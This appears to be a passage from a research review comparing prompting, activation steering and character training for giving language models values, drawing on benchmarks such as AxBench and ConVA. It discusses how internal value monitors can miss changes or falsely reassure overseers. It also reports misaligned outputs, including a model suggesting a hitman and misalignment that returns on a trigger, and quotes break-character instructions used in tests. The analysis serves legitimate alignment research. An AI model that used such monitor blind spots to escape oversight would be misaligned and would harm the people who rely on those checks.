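*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared the methods on sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept. A judge model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the user's request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the request scores 0.

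The table shows the average of two sets of results for each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steering, direction learned by training (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering, difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Steering, sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Han and colleagues compute their value vectors as differences in means, a method that scores less than a quarter as high as prompting in the larger model. Prompting also improved a lot with the larger model, while steering did not. This ranking may not hold for values, though. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of concepts leans towards those tied to particular words, and a prompt can easily make a model mention a bridge, for example. A model that values security should change what it recommends, perhaps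 without using the word "security".

A later paper, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), brought sparse autoencoders close to the benchmark's LoRA score by using supervision to select and label the features. LoRA itself scored well below prompting, so prompting still ranks first.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, pose a more serious challenge to it. They let a model write an answer under a prompt, ran the same answer through the model without the prompt, and subtracted the two sets of activations at each token. What remains is the prompt's contribution. It was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They then trained a small add-on to imitate the prompt:

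**a**′ = **a** + αλ(**a**)**z**

Here **z** is a fixed direction, α sets the overall strength, and λ(**a**) is a strength that the add-on calculates from each activation. Heyman and Vandeputte report that this method outperforms existing steering methods and compares favourably with prompting, on AxBench and for persona traits.

Their finding affects how to read the steering experiments on values, because the constant push that Han and colleagues apply only roughly copies what a prompt does and may itself cause some of the side effects they found. The add-on's success also suggests that much of a prompt's effect runs along one direction, although Heyman and Vandeputte note that this doesn't hold for every instruction. Their subtraction can't isolate a default value this way, because a default value has no instruction to delete.

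*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found steering stronger than prompting for Schwartz values. It introduced ConVA, which later served as a baseline for NeVA. To find the direction for a value, Jin, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 texts that express it, then rewrite each text to oppose the value while keeping the setting and sentence structure.

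The matching matters because the two groups of texts would otherwise differ in subject as well as in their stance on the value. When Jin and colleagues asked for texts for and against security without matching them, 22 of the 25 most frequent words in each group were missing from the other group's top 25. The texts for security often used words like "digital" and "financial". With matched pairs, the number of missing words fell to 8. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups using the model's activations, and the value vector is the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest.

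Han and colleagues count this as a study of default values because they find the vector without using a value prompt. But the model is reading GPT-4o's texts instead of writing its own answers, so the vector may have more to do with recognising a value than with favouring it.

ConVA steers only when two conditions hold. First, a separate value detector, called the gate, must classify the user's input as related to values. Second, the value classifier must give the current activation a probability below a chosen threshold *P*<sub>0</sub>. ConVA then adds the shortest push along the value vector that reaches the threshold:

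ε = (ln(*P*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *P*<sub>0</sub>)) − *s*) / |**w**|

Here *s* is the classifier's raw score for the activation, and |**w**| is the length of its weight vector. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is 0.9, the target score is about 2.2. If |**w**| is 2, an activation that scores −1 gets a push of 1.6, and one that already scores 3 gets none.

Jin and colleagues asked three people to judge whether answers from Llama-2-7b-chat prioritised the intended value. Depending on the judge, ConVA succeeded in 79 to 87 per cent of cases, compared with 47 to 52 per cent for steering with a constant vector and 30 to 43 per cent for prompting.

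The prompts in this comparison were weak. One tells the model that it has "a high level of hedonism", defines hedonism, and asks whether Sarah should spend her bonus on a luxurious vacation or save it for her child's education. It doesn't ask the model to apply its own hedonism to Sarah's decision, or even to choose. Llama 2 often lists pros and cons, which counts as a failure. AxBench's prompts, which a language model wrote for each concept, are a fairer test of what prompting can do. ConVA's effectiveness also varies, and it did much worse on Achievement in the NeVA experiments.

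Some comparisons change both the method and the model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviours, but it uses GPT-4 for the prompting baseline and Llama 3.1 8B for steering and fine-tuning.

### Resistance to contrary instructions

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) trained 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, into three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each character started as a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution in its system prompt and answered questions in character. The small model answered the same questions without the constitution, then was trained to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. In a second stage, it was trained on 12,000 of its own texts, in which it reflected on its character or talked to a copy of itself. The training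 thus largely copied a prompted character into the small model, which then showed it by default.

To test how robust the characters were, Maiya and colleagues appended instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 user requests. A classifier predicted which of the 11 characters had written each answer. Models prompted to play a character often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Steered characters were much more robust in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Trained characters were the easiest to recognise on average.

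The test partly favors trained models. One of its eight instructions tells the model to ignore previous stylistic instructions and respond as it normally would. A trained model can follow this instruction and stay in character, because the character has become its normal way of responding, whereas a prompted model has to drop the character. Another instruction asks for the style of a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", which conflicts with a sarcastic character whether it was prompted or trained. Because the published averages combine all eight instructions, separate results for these two kinds would be needed to show how much of training's advantage is resistance and how much is only a different default.

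If trained values are more robust than prompted ones, that isn't evidence that the two use separate components. Even if an instruction and a trained disposition activate the same representation of sarcasm, a second instruction can cancel the first without affecting the trained disposition.

Steering can also work against contrary instructions. When Jin and colleagues told the model to play someone who violates a value, ConVA worked about as well as it did without the hostile prompt. This is partly because the formula gives a larger push when the score is lower. If the hostile prompt lowers the score in the example from −1 to −3, the push grows from 1.6 to 2.6 to compensate. ConVA gave slightly better control with a supportive prompt than with a hostile one.

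### Persistence over a long conversation

Prompted characters fade as a conversation continues. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), an earlier study of LLaMA-2-70B found significant drift within eight rounds of the model talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews similar findings and one proposed cause, the decay of attention to the system prompt. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens available to it. If it divided this total equally, a 50-token prompt would get 10 per cent of it in a conversation of 500 tokens and 1 per cent in one of 5,000. Real heads give some tokens more attention than others, but the tokens added as a conversation grows can still draw attention away from the prompt.

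Trained values also drift during a conversation, even though they don't depend on the model attending to tokens in a prompt. *The Assistant Axis* used GPT-5 to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with models that had no system prompt. The models stayed in the Assistant's usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

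*ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long coding sessions among 23 frontier models from 10 organisations, though the size and onset of the drift varied. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably reset the models. Most of this evidence comes from models reading transcripts produced by another model, so models may drift differently in response to their own work.

A trained model can also revert to its old default character when the conversation already contains a reply in that character. Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question, then asked the trained model to "Tell me more". The classifier recognised the intended character with F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.84 (1 is perfect) after the first stage of training alone, and 0.86 to 0.95 after both stages. With both stages, training seems fairly durable, but the experiment has no prompted baseline and covers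 only one follow-up.

Prompts can disappear for reasons unrelated to the model. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a fault that makes several agent tools lose the system prompt when they resume a saved session. The persona still appears in the conversation's history but no longer has the system prompt's authority, and whether it survives depends on what happens next. Training avoids this failure. None of these studies compares a trained and a prompted version of the same value over the same long conversation, so the size of training's advantage is unknown.

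### Naturalness, ability and cost

Han and colleagues cite earlier findings that explicit instructions can make answers less natural and exaggerate the target value. They recommend default expression when variety and naturalness matter, and prompted expression when control matters. Maiya and colleagues tested coherence, which is close to naturalness, by asking a judge model to choose the more coherent of two in-character answers. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained character's answer.

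| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

The advantage over prompting is large in two models, but Gemma's result is only about one standard error above 50 per cent. Maiya and colleagues had the impression that Gemma exaggerates less than the other two when prompted, so exaggeration may depend on the model as much as on the method.

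The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, whose answers the small models had learned to imitate, so its judgments may have been biased toward a style close to its own. The trained models had also learned from a larger model playing the character, while the prompted baseline depended on a small model's ability to play it, so part of the gain could come from the better teacher. The baseline's prompt may also have encouraged overacting, since it describes an assistant with "a deep desire" to express its core traits.

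ConVA's fluency score is at least 97 per cent for every value, but it measures only grammar, so it is weak evidence of naturalness. In one example, the prompted model calls traditional holidays meaningful but recommends a balance with modern celebrations. The model steered with ConVA calls them "a source of joy and connection" and urges people to cherish them. The one-sided answer does better on the judge's question, although many users would find the balanced one more natural.

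Of the three methods, steering most clearly reduces general ability. In AxBench, stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the request. On four subjects from the MMLU exam, Llama 2 scored 47.6 per cent without ConVA, 45.5 per cent with it, and 27.2 per cent with the gate removed. Guessing would score about 25 per cent. The gate therefore protects ability by keeping ConVA switched off. It should open for questions that involve both values and difficult facts, such as whether to accept a risky operation, but Jin and colleagues don't measure accuracy on such questions.

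Character training did less damage. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses only for the malicious character, whose constitution encourages misleading advice, but their figures also suggest a loss on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Qwen's score there fell from 54.7 per cent to 47.9 with a character devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with a loving one, a drop of about six standard errors. The same two characters raised Qwen's score on another benchmark by more than ten points, so training seems to have changed how Qwen handles these tests.

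None of these scores measures the main practical advantages of prompts. A value prompt takes one sentence, anyone can read it, and a developer can change it between conversations. Character training used about 14 million tokens of text for each combination of model and character, and people can't tell what the model has learned by reading the finished weights. Training makes sense when a value has to hold for every user, including those who try to remove it, or when overacting would spoil the product. Developers can also use both, by refining a character as a prompt and then training the version that works into the model.

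### Testing a prompted persona to learn about defaults

Suppose a safety team wants to know how a purchasing agent would behave if training had made it value power. Training one would take time, so the team writes "You value Power" in the system prompt and watches how the agent behaves. Some evidence from GPT-4o supports this shortcut, because persona instructions and harmful fine-tuning both activate the model's toxic persona feature.

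If the mechanisms are fully shared, the prompted agent is a good stand-in once the team has matched the strength of the value. If they are partly shared, the agent will also show effects of being instructed, such as repeating the value's name. Running the same test with prompts for other values would help identify these effects, since they should appear whichever value is prompted. If the mechanisms are separate, the team would learn little beyond how the model plays a power-seeking character.

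Even if prompted and default values share all their mechanisms, the test can't show whether the agent values power by default, because a prompt shows what a mechanism does when active, not how active it is without the prompt. Maiya and colleagues use a better method for that question. They tell a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it has chosen, and a judge infers the choice from the answer. Repeating this 25,000 times gives each of about 150 traits a chess-style rating.

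The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training for the loving character. The models also chose opposing traits less often, although the constitutions describe only the desired ones. The method still depends on instructing the model to adopt a trait, but the model chooses which one.

A prompted stand-in could also make the team too confident that a trained agent would be easy to correct. A user may easily talk the prompted agent out of pursuing power, but the break-character results suggest that a trained one would be harder to correct.

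The stand-in may also express the trait in the wrong way. When a user complained about her husband, a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code suggested a hitman, while the malicious character that Maiya and colleagues trained into Llama asked which parts of the marriage felt suffocating and whether there was any reason to continue. Someone looking for overt malice would miss the second answer.

### Monitoring defaults with a direction from prompts

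A company might extract a direction for power from prompted answers and measure its model's activations along that direction after each round of training. This is attractive because prompts produce clear examples of any value on request, and because difference-in-means vectors are far better at detection than at steering. In AxBench, they had an average AUROC of 0.942, meaning that a text containing the concept scored higher than one without it about 94 per cent of the time.

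A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914 on the same task, so most of the task can be done without looking inside the model. An internal monitor is useful mainly when a value affects a decision without showing in the wording, and AxBench doesn't test such cases. Most of a monitor's alarms can also be false when the value is rare. If 1 per cent of answers express a value, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, only about 16 per cent of its alarms are correct.

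If default and prompted values share all their mechanisms, a direction found from prompts would measure the default accurately, and the company could calibrate it by prompting the model to express the value more or less strongly. If they share only some, the monitor would miss some changes and register others that had not happened. How much it misses depends on the angle between the default and prompted vectors. If the angles are about 16 to 43 degrees, as Han and colleagues' figures suggest, a shift along the default vector would register at 96 to 73 per cent of its true size, which would be accurate enough for most purposes.

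False signs of change are the bigger problem. Prompted vectors share a component that may reflect compliance or playing a character. If a new round of training changed only that component, the readings for all ten values could rise together while the model's priorities stayed the same. The company could subtract the average change across the ten values, but this would also hide any real change they share.

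If the mechanisms were separate, the monitor's reading could stay flat while the model's defaults changed, which would be worse than having no monitor because it would falsely reassure people. Persona vectors have partly predicted the effects of fine-tuning, so the monitor is unlikely to fail completely for character traits. A second direction, extracted from default answers, would give some protection in all three cases. But neither direction would reveal a value that appears only in situations the company doesn't test, such as the misalignment that returned when a user mentioned a fishing trip.

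### Serving and simulating people with different values

Pluralistic alignment tries to make models reflect each person's values instead of giving everyone the same default. Prompts are the obvious tool, since a company can't easily train a model for each user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested this approach with the survey answers of 152 people, chosen from 959 Americans for the variety of their values. They also wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict.

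The method rates each value's relevance to a question as 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies this by the value's importance to the user, measured relative to that user's average. The two values with the highest products become the targets. For example, a question about changing jobs might have a relevance of 1 for Security and Achievement and 0.5 for Stimulation. If the user's importance scores for these values are 1.2, −0.4 and 0.6, the products are 1.2, −0.4 and 0.3, so the model is prompted to target Security and Stimulation and to give Achievement low priority.

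Answers matched users' profiles better when the prompt included selected values than when it included a full profile of 19 values or demographic details. Adding steering or a small trained module for each value improved the match further, and the trained modules did best. This doesn't show that prompting and training use different mechanisms, because the effects of two interventions on the same mechanism can also add up. The match score measures whether an answer expresses a user's priorities, not whether the user would choose what the answer recommends.

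Self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to steer. Jin and colleagues also had less success with power, both with ConVA and with their baselines, so the difficulty probably lies more in the models than in any one method. Models may therefore give the least suitable advice to people who care most about status.

If default and prompted values share one mechanism, a prompt can in principle produce the same answers as a model trained for that user, though some defaults may be too strong for a one-sentence prompt to override. If they share only part of a mechanism, prompted answers will fit each user's priorities but have the same mannerisms for everyone, such as naming the value too often. If the mechanisms are separate, the original defaults will still shape answers on anything the prompt doesn't cover, and trained modules would be worth the extra training.

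Mannerisms matter more when researchers use prompted models to simulate people, for example to predict how the public will react to a pension reform. Someone who values security may still support a risky reform out of loyalty to a party or because a friend recommends it. A model with the prompt "You value Security" may oppose it nearly every time, so the simulated public would look more divided than the real one. Persona prompts also change models' self-reports more than their behaviour, so a simulated survey could look realistic while simulated choices did not. These problems would remain even if prompted and default values shared all their mechanisms, because a person's values are only one influence on what they do.

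Pluralism also affects how to judge ConVA's ability to override a hostile prompt. This ability is useful against someone trying to misuse a model, but ConVA would also override the prompt of a user who sincerely cares little for tradition and asks for advice on that basis. A company that trains or steers a value firmly into a model has to decide which users may change it, and it can't give any user that option with a method that resists every contrary instruction.
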